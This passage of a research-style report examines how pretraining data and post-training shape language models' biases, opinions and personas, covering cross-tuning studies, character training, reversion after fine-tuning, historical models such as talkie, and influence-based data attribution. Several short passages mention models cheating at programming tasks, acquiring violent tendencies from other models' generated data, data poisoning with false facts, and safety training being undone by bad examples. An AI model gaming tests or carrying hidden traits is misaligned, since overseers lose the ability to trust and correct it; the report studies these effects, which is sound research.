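The first term is 3², because each base model's average is 3 points from the overall average. The second is 6², because each post-training average is 6 points from it. Adding the two average effects still leaves a 1-point error in each score, so the interaction term is 1². Post-training then accounts for 65% of the variance and the base model for 16%.

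These shares depend on the options compared. If the two post-training sets were nearly identical, the base model's share would be much larger, even if the forum's effect were the same. A finding that pretraining explains most of the difference between two models may therefore not hold for another pair.

### Swapping the instruction data of two models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this two-by-two design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

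The researchers started with two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. OLMo is usually instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated every pairing with three random seeds.

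They then measured 32 biases. For most, the model answered 1,000 pairs of questions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. In a test of anchoring, for instance, both questions asked what share of a budget to allocate, but one first asked whether the share should be above 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means a bias opposite to the usual human one.

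Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the researchers asked whether the lists resembled each other more among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers also compared answers scenario by scenario, and repeated that version with six models that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

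| Grouping | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Chosen by a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model fit better than grouping them by instruction data in every comparison, and the algorithm, which had no labels, mostly grouped them by base model too. But all the scores were low. On the 32 biases, models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were 4% closer. Instruction data also had a statistically significant effect in the scenario comparison.

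### How much of it was chance

The seed seems to have more than the small effect that Itzhak and colleagues describe. In their published scores, three T5 models trained on Flan with different seeds all scored 0.51 on a broad knowledge test, but they scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. Researchers who had trained only the third model would have reported a strong bias.

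The variance in the same scores can be divided as in Larch's example. Pooled across all 32 biases, and after correcting for the chance variation that remains in an average of three runs, the base model, which reflects pretraining, accounts for about 13% of the variance, roughly twice the 6% from the instruction data. The interaction between the two accounts for 4%, and chance variation between seeds accounts for the remaining three-quarters or so.

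Biases also differ in which training stage they depend on. The framing effect varied with the base model, averaging 0.52 and 0.47 in the two kinds of OLMo model but 0.11 and 0.13 in the T5 models. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, varied with the instruction data. It was 0.19 and 0.17 after Tulu-2, and −0.09 and −0.02 after Flan.

The base models' larger share may not come from the text they were trained on, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training method. The researchers also chose them partly because instruction training had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are much closer in size and design, which makes text a more plausible cause, but their developers have not published their corpora. That comparison is also weak because it includes only six models.

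To save money, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, so the experiment may understate the effect of instruction data. It also measured cognitive biases rather than values, and a model's susceptibility to anchoring is little evidence of whether it would put honesty above kindness.

### Traits that later training can set

Studies of models' opinions find that later training plays a larger role. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two sets of demonstrations, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). They asked each model 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed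 neutral.

The models adopted the stances in the demonstrations they were trained on. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was assembled to teach opinions, so a developer who picks one for convenience is also making a contingent choice, at a later stage of the process.

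Bhatia and colleagues report that later training on preference pairs changed these stances little, because the better and worse answers in popular datasets usually take the same position. But their figures include some sizeable exceptions, such as a 0.27 rise in support on climate change with one training method. When they wrote pairs whose answers took opposite positions, one method raised support on immigration by 0.53. They did not measure how much the base models contributed.

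Developers can also shape personality directly through character training, which is post-training aimed at an assistant's manner and values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic one and a loving one. To train a smaller model, they built preference pairs with a larger model's in-character answers as the preferred responses and the smaller model's ordinary answers as the rejected ones. They then had the smaller model write 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself, and trained it on those.

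To see what had changed, the researchers repeatedly offered a model two of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. Another model guessed the choice from the reply, and 25,000 such guesses gave a ranking of traits. Before the training, Qwen 2.5 was more formal, Llama 3.1 more colloquial and Gemma 3 more excitable. The average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after all three were trained to be loving.

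When a conversation began with an answer from the original model, the trained models also usually returned to their new character in the next reply. So a modest amount of further training removed most of the difference between these three assistants on this test. That difference may not have come from pretraining, because Maiya and colleagues started with finished assistants from three companies. The test may also exaggerate how alike the models became, because all three learned from the same teacher model, which then served as the judge.

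The pattern extends to much larger models in at least one family. In 2026, Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on demonstrations, skipping later stages such as reinforcement learning. On tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the released ones. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added little to these traits, but the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the demonstrations. The team warns against extending the result to other developers' models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that deleting the demonstrations that show a bad trait often works poorly as a way to remove it.

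Another 2026 project followed 265 values through the training of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant. Their ranking changed most during training on demonstrations and preference pairs, and least during reinforcement learning. Demonstrations made the model more cautious, and preference pairs then undid much of that. The researchers also tried to predict such changes from the post-training data alone. They generally did better than chance but called the results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rose and fell with the model's general readiness to refuse requests, so a method that predicted only refusals would have seemed to predict changes in many of them.

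Outsiders can't easily judge how much commercial developers rely on character training. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, says that the public literature had barely explored it by mid-2026, and that developers make small changes to an assistant's personality over time without reporting them in benchmarks. If two companies' assistants differ in warmth, this unpublished work is at least as plausible an explanation as the web pages and books the assistants were trained on.

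### Whether models revert to what they first learned

Later training could also cover up the base model's tendencies without removing them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs them. They compare the training datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiff springs stretch less than the weak ones, and a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. In symbols,

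(size of dataset) × (change in how well the model fits it) ≈ the same for every dataset

If Larch pretrained on six trillion tokens and post-trained on six billion, a small disturbance would damage the fit to the post-training data about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation assumes the model learned all the datasets together, although real training uses them in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text, an assumption the researchers call the main weakness of their theory.

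In their first experiment, they saved copies of a model at three points during instruction training, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes substantial (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the loss could also be lower because a model returns readily to any state it has recently left, or because an earlier copy's answers are more predictable.

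In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, then levelled off. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in versions of one model with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity across all of pretraining and post-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), one of the papers that build on this idea, links the reversion to training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

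*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general pull towards the past. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and varied the share of examples that took each side. The models' answers were more lopsided than the examples. When 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a Llama model gave the Democratic answer on 72% of the questions where its answer matched either party's.

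The researchers then retrained eleven versions of that model, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of demonstrations with a roughly even mix of Republican and Democratic examples brought every version back to the middle. Training on preference pairs kept more of the original leaning, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach the middle.

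A model's earlier training could still matter after its score had changed. When the prompt told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other group's answer, those that had been neutral through both stages of training switched sides on 58% of questions. Models that had started out partisan and ended up neutral switched on only 5% to 7%. Partly undoing the later training also restored the earlier leaning far more often when the later training had reversed it than when the two stages had agreed.

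These leanings may not be opinions in the full sense. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the training's effect usually reversed too, so the models had partly learned which option numbers to choose. The early leanings also came from a first round of post-training, not from pretraining. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, which addresses pretraining more directly, reports that material making up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture survives later training better than the same kind of material introduced afterwards. Its experiments concern skills and specialist subjects, but they fit Minder and colleagues' finding that first-person comments had more effect when they appeared from the start.

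Reversion matters most to people who train a released model further. If nobody retrains Larch's assistant, a tendency that retraining would bring back may never reappear.

### When a source has the opposite effect on the assistant

A source's effect can change direction as well as weaken. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a dataset of filtered web text, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They varied 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different seeds on each mixture.

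The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. The researchers then reduced the toxicity by steering the models' activations away from the direction that represents toxic text. After steering, models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than models trained on none, though toxicity rose again at the highest shares.

A small experiment suggests why. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. The researchers measured a concept's entanglement as

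E = the largest value of |v · w| over every other concept

where v is the concept's direction, w is the direction of another concept, and both have length 1. In a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as its share of the data grew. If toxicity has a direction of its own, steering can push hard against it without damaging much else. In line with this, simple classifiers that read the larger models' activations recognised toxic text slightly better when the model had trained on 4chan.

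The finished model's toxicity is the base model's toxicity minus the amount that later treatment removes. To use invented figures, training on a forum might raise the base model's toxicity from 40 to 45 but also raise the amount removed from 15 to 25. The finished model's toxicity would then fall from 25 to 20, even though the base model became more toxic. Tice and colleagues saw a similar reversal when early exposure to stories of misbehaving AIs left the finished assistant better behaved.

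Older experiments had already shown that filtering can have drawbacks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from the corpus made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. Surprisingly, filtering for quality made the model produce more toxic text.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. They tested small models and relied on steering and prompts, whereas developers mostly use demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. They also added 4chan data on top of the clean text, while a developer with a fixed budget would have to drop other text to make room for it. Still, the result shows that if Larch tested its two base models for bluntness, it could not assume that the finished assistants would differ in the same direction.

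### Which stage governs which traits

The findings on biases and opinions conflict less than they seem to. Few examples in Tulu-2 or Flan involve anchoring or framing, whereas WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers to political questions. Later training seems to control the traits its examples cover. In a commercial assistant, these probably include refusals, tone, stances on familiar controversies and any trait the developer names in character training. Pretraining has more influence on habits the examples rarely cover, and on how easily later training can change a trait. The Persona Selection Model also predicts this pattern.

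When a model behaves the same way before and after post-training, it can be hard to tell which stage of training is responsible. Olmo 3's political stances, for example, matched its training text both before and after post-training. If the forum affected Larch's finished assistant, the effect would most likely appear in unusual situations that nobody thought to write examples for.

### How large a difference must be

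To count as more than chance, a difference between two models' average scores should exceed roughly

2.8 × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of runs of each model. The formula assumes that s is already well known. If three runs of each model are the only evidence for it, 2.8 becomes about 3.9.

Liu and colleagues measured s on a scale from 0 to 1 and found values between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. With one run of each model, the smallest detectable difference would therefore be between 0.03 and 0.21. At the largest s, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 18 runs of each model. For cognitive biases, s was typically about 0.14 on a scale twice as long, so single runs would have to differ by nearly 0.4.

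All these figures come from repeating only the later training, and repeating pretraining as well could increase the spread. Tice and colleagues found a 6-point gap between their filtered and unfiltered assistants. With one run of each model, that gap would exceed chance only if s were below about 0.02, which is near the bottom of the range Liu and colleagues found on a different test.

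## What a model trained without the modern web shows

Chance and post-training make it hard to explain how assistants differ. Another obstacle is that assistants from rival developers are alike in many ways. If this is because they were trained on much of the same web text, researchers cannot identify that text's effects by comparing the assistants with one another, but they might by comparing them with a model trained on different text.

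### How alike rival models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

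Randomly paired answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests. Answers to the same request score higher partly because they share a subject and a format, as any two descriptions of an iPhone case do. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The typical pair scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs passed 0.8, the threshold for counting two answers as convergent. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so a shared request doesn't explain all of their likeness. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows how much more varied human answers would have been.

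Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, and changing the prompt increased the variety. Both studies measured the wording and ideas of answers, and two assistants that share a metaphor could still differ in how readily they tell a user that a business plan is bad.

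### What could make them alike

Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, because developers keep their training details private. The shared web is an obvious candidate, since most developers start from Common Crawl and the web corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined had nearly identical political leanings. Post-training could have the same effect if developers reward similar kinds of answers. Companies also sell to many of the same customers, who mostly want a polite, reliable assistant, so they have a reason to make similar products even if they train on different text.

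Another candidate is text that other models wrote, which pulls corpora together. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 20% of the metaphors about time in one developer's corpus involve a river, and 40% in another's. Both developers then replace a share q of these passages with text from the same model, which uses the river 80% of the time. The gap between the corpora shrinks to

(1 − q) × 20 percentage points

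If q is a half, the rates become 50% and 60%, so the corpora are closer to each other and both contain more rivers than before. The K2 Team added such text on purpose, but other developers may pick it up from the web unintentionally.

Traits can also pass between models through text that doesn't visibly express them. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models acquired a fondness for owls, or violent tendencies, from data generated by other models, even though the data contained no references to violence. This may be one reason commercial assistants resemble each other, but the finding doesn't show how much of the resemblance it explains.

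Training a model on a different collection of text would help separate these causes. If a model that never saw the web shares a trait with today's assistants, the trait doesn't depend on web text. If it lacks the trait, web text may be the cause, provided that little else about the model has changed.

### talkie and its web twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. They trained talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States, so copyright law determined which period's norms the model learned.

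They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing on FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. They share the twin on talkie-lm, the project's page on a model-sharing site, for controlled comparisons.

On standard tests, talkie performed similarly to its twin in language understanding and numeracy but worse in knowledge. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. In a separate Python programming test, models trained on the old text did far worse than models trained on the web, even with example programs to learn from. Their few correct solutions were one-line programs or small edits to the examples, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to turn an encoder into a decoder.

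Test questions written in modern English can also put a historical model at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, examined this with a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday event. They kept questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose, so that baking cookies might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, but barely changed for talkie's base model, from 51.2% to 52.3%. Qwen3-4B's lead therefore shrank from 15 points to 1.7. A personality questionnaire in modern English could mislead in the same way.

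Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the twins' values or personas. Levine and colleagues say that models like talkie could improve understanding of personas and dispositions, but their tests cover abilities. Talkie has a chat version and its twin is only a base model, so a fair comparison would have to start from the two base models.

### What historical models have shown about values

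The closest thing to a comparison of values uses GPT-5.5 in place of the twin. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned twelve old opinion-poll questions into sentences for the two models to complete. For one item, the models had to say what they thought of a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household, and why. The researchers then had 240 people talk with one of the models and predict its answers to four of the items.

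Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, both before and after seeing a model's answers. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who saw answers from talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who saw GPT-5.5's. So talkie's answers evidently gave people a less flattering picture of the past. But the experiment measured the participants' beliefs. The researchers had also chosen the twelve items from about 420 and fixed one answer for each, partly based on how easily a participant could guess it. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff date.

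Evidence about talkie's persona is mostly anecdotal. In an online post, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, the model describes itself as an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who studied law but never practised. The question invited a human answer, so this is weak evidence that talkie lacks the modern idea of an AI assistant. Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, asked the model who it was while turning single neurons up or down, and the replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser and a water-hen. Breen built on a similar collection for Qwen, which suggests a way to compare the characters available in old and modern text. But Breen highlighted replies for their strangeness, so they don't show how common such characters are.

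Historical models can also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack analyzed talkie and found serious historical distortions. The headline describes the model as exclusionary, racist and sexist.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives examples from Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. When prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. A larger one imitated a demographic report and invented figures that contradicted each other. When given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The paper notes that the first prompt names the topic, so the responses to it show only that a user can draw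 the prejudice out. A model trained on the modern web might also respond badly to that phrase, but there is no otherwise matching model to compare.

Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team at the University of Zurich, could provide better evidence. According to daily.dev's summary, the models have four billion parameters, were trained on 80 billion tokens, and have cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably than modern models told to play a part. They promise detailed results but give no figures.

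### What else differs between the twins

Some flaws in the comparison would make talkie and its twin look more alike than their training data are. Later text can leak into a historical corpus through wrong dates, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove such text, but talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM, their own model with a 1913 cutoff, could answer a question about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library records sometimes date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began.

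These leaks of facts seem to be small. Luo and colleagues asked talkie's chat version about events before and after its cutoff. By a lenient standard, it could explain 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. Leaked values are harder to find, since an attitude has no date that a program can check. Luo and colleagues list later social values among the leaks that their tests might miss.

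Scanning errors work in the opposite direction and could create differences unrelated to what people wrote. All of talkie's text came from paper, and most of it was converted from page images by older optical character recognition software. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". Given the same amount of computing, models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. A weaker model tends to answer questionnaires closer to random, so if talkie scored lower than its twin on agreeableness, scanning errors could be part of the reason.

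The twins' training texts differ in source as well as date. Most of talkie's text is print, which usually had to get past an editor or publisher, while almost anyone can put up a web page. If talkie turned out more formal than its twin, the cause could be the period or the editing. To separate the two, researchers could compare a model trained on recent printed books, like those Anthropic bought and scanned, with one trained on web pages from the same years. They could also compare Ranke-4B's 1913 and 1929 versions, which differ in period but use roughly the same kind of source.

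A historical library holds only some of the texts from any period. About 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, so what the model learned about the world before 1914 depends on what one university acquired and kept. The Brown corpus similarly depended on the collections of two libraries in Providence.

### How a modern manner got into talkie

Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern habits out of the chat version. Ready-made demonstrations would have taught talkie what people now expect of an assistant, so the researchers made their own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. After this training, talkie still followed instructions poorly. The researchers then had it answer synthetic prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained talkie towards the ones it judged better. Claude's average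 rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the researchers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

After the judging stage, an earlier version with seven billion parameters answered in listicles, the numbered or bulleted format common in web articles and chatbot replies. A judge can produce this habit without writing any of the training text. Suppose a model writes 5% of its answers as lists, and a judge compares two answers at a time and always prefers a list. At least one of the two is a list in 1 − 0.95² of cases, or about 10%. If training raises the model's own rate to match the winners, and the process repeats, the rate rises from about 10% to 19%, 34%, 56% and then 81%. Real training is less regular, but a mild preference applied many times can have a similar result.

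The finished 7B model tended to write lists even though it was trained without the web, so anyone who saw only that model might have concluded that the tendency comes from language in general. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, raises the same difficulty. It found that no model fully escapes a style shared by language models, and that talkie is only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. Next-token training might produce some sameness whatever the training data, or the sameness might come from Claude's preferences. Earlier work makes the second explanation more plausible. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small base model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced period style much better than a contemporary model did.

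Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. Each of its example answers could use only words from the pre-1913 passage it was based on, apart from a short list of function words. However, in a version with about a thousand examples, Claude Opus wrote most of the instructions and another modern model helped to choose the best answers, so modern taste still influenced the selection. It may therefore be safest to compare values between the base models, before any judge is involved.

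### Replacing a library and replacing a shelf

Almost no developer would give up as much of the web as Levine and colleagues did. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, the largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Commercial developers mostly add books, licensed archives or their own users' posts to a large body of web text that their competitors also have.

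A large gap between talkie and its twin would leave open whether two real developers' corpora differ enough to matter, because effects are not proportional to the amount of text replaced, as the forum calculation showed. Suppose the twins differed by 30 points on a 100-point scale of bluntness after identical post-training. Larch's choice between the forum and the books affects 1.7% of its corpus. If effects were proportional, that choice would account for about half a point, which few experiments could detect.

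A small gap between talkie and its twin might be more informative about the effects of developers' data choices. If replacing almost the whole corpus leaves a trait unchanged, replacing one source probably won't change it much either. This inference could fail if the effects of period and source cancel out, or if the new source contains material that is scarce in both corpora. Writing about AI assistants, for example, is almost entirely absent from talkie's corpus and makes up only a small part of its twin's.

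Researchers could test intermediate mixtures by replacing 2%, 10% and 50% of the twin's web text with text from before 1931, and training a model on each mixture with several seeds. The 2% replacement would be closest to a choice developers face.

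## Tracing a trait to a source, and the records this requires

An experiment with data mixtures starts from a body of text and measures its effect. Someone who notices that Larch's assistant is oddly formal has to work backward from the trait to the text behind it. They can search the corpus for matching passages, estimate how much each document influenced the model, or retrain the model without a source they suspect. Each method takes more compute than the one before it and gives better evidence about the cause.

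### Searching the corpus for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares an assistant's answer with all of the assistant's training text. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, that text is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training text, keeps the rarest (about one for every twenty tokens of the answer), and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index is in alphabetical order, so the program can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary.

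Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a match as a cause of the answer. The model may have learned the same thing from pages that worded it differently, which exact matching misses. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this problem by renaming variables in pieces of code and then searching for the originals. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source first.

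Values are harder to search for than phrases. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral dilemmas. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's small share is expected because a decision is only a few words long, but that leaves little text to search for. If Larch's assistant writes "I should be delighted to assist", a search might turn up Victorian letters, hotel websites and chatbot transcripts without showing which of them influenced the assistant.

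### Estimating influence

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one document had been missing from its training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the output being explained, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how quickly the loss on z changes as that weight changes. The Hessian, H, is a table of numbers that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into the distance the weights would move, taking into account the loss on all the other documents. The ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number.

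Removing z from a set of n documents raises the loss on z′ by about I ÷ n. Suppose a model has only one weight, the gradient is 2 for the output and 6 for the document, and H is 4. Then I is 2 × 6 ÷ 4 = 3, and removing the document from a set of 1,000 would raise the loss on the output by about 0.003. If H were 8, because changing the weight raised the loss on the other documents more sharply, the effect would be half as large.

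The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and a language model's loss is flat in some directions and curves downward in others. The Hessian is also too big to compute. For a model with seven billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method uses a rough approximation.

Researchers can check the estimates by retraining the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test. Researchers remove a random subset of the training examples, use the influence scores to predict how the loss on an output will change, and then retrain the model to measure the actual change. They repeat this for many subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means that the predictions put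 every subset in the right order, and guessing scores about 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran this test on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, after removing random 1% subsets of its instruction data. Their method, MAGIC, scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC follows each example's effect through every step of training instead of relying on the finished weights. It also keeps the seed fixed, so it predicts how one particular run would have turned out with different data. To learn how a source affects models in general, a researcher would have to average over several seeds.

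Each prediction requires a pass back through the whole training run, which takes about as much compute as the training did. Chen and colleagues point out that one pass can cover any weighted sum of outputs, so a trait score that averages a thousand answers would need only one pass. That would give Larch an estimate for every document at once, using roughly as much compute as retraining the model without one source. But so far the method has worked on fine-tuning and small models, with random examples removed. Removing a whole forum would be a larger and less random change.

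Other tests check whether the highest-scoring documents are the ones the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without a particular kind of sentence, such as those containing "himself" or "herself", and confirmed that the model needed those sentences to learn the pattern. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test item were of that kind. The best influence method reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for "himself" and "herself", where a simple search for shared words reached 100%.

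Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one of the two. Some of these sentences may still have helped, since models also learn from indirect evidence. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data and found that removing the ten highest-scoring examples for each and retraining made the model repeat the falsehood less often. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing a language model's data.

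### Why a trait is harder to trace than a fact

A model's manner can come from millions of documents, far more than the few a fact may depend on. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attribution methods find the source documents when more of them teach the same fact. The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document stated a fact, the TRAK method found it about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated the fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. A second method's success rate fell from 70% to 45%.

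Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and standard methods dilute their scores with those of all the other tokens. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens, along with a change to the loss, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Formality may not be concentrated in a few tokens, because it can show in long sentences and missing contractions throughout a document.

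Work on toxic text shows the same difficulty in pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores for influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores mixed real abuse with common function words and with stray offensive words in harmless text. Penalizing about 2% of tokens, chosen for their toxic surroundings, reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

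Suppose that the forum's 100 billion tokens came from 500 million posts, and that Larch had trained on them all, making the assistant 4 points blunter. The average post would have contributed eight billionths of a point. Matlin and colleagues note that summed scores do not equal the effect of a group, so adding up the scores of all the posts may not recover the 4 points. If the model can learn the same habit from thousands of posts, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each can score close to zero even if removing all of them would have a large effect.

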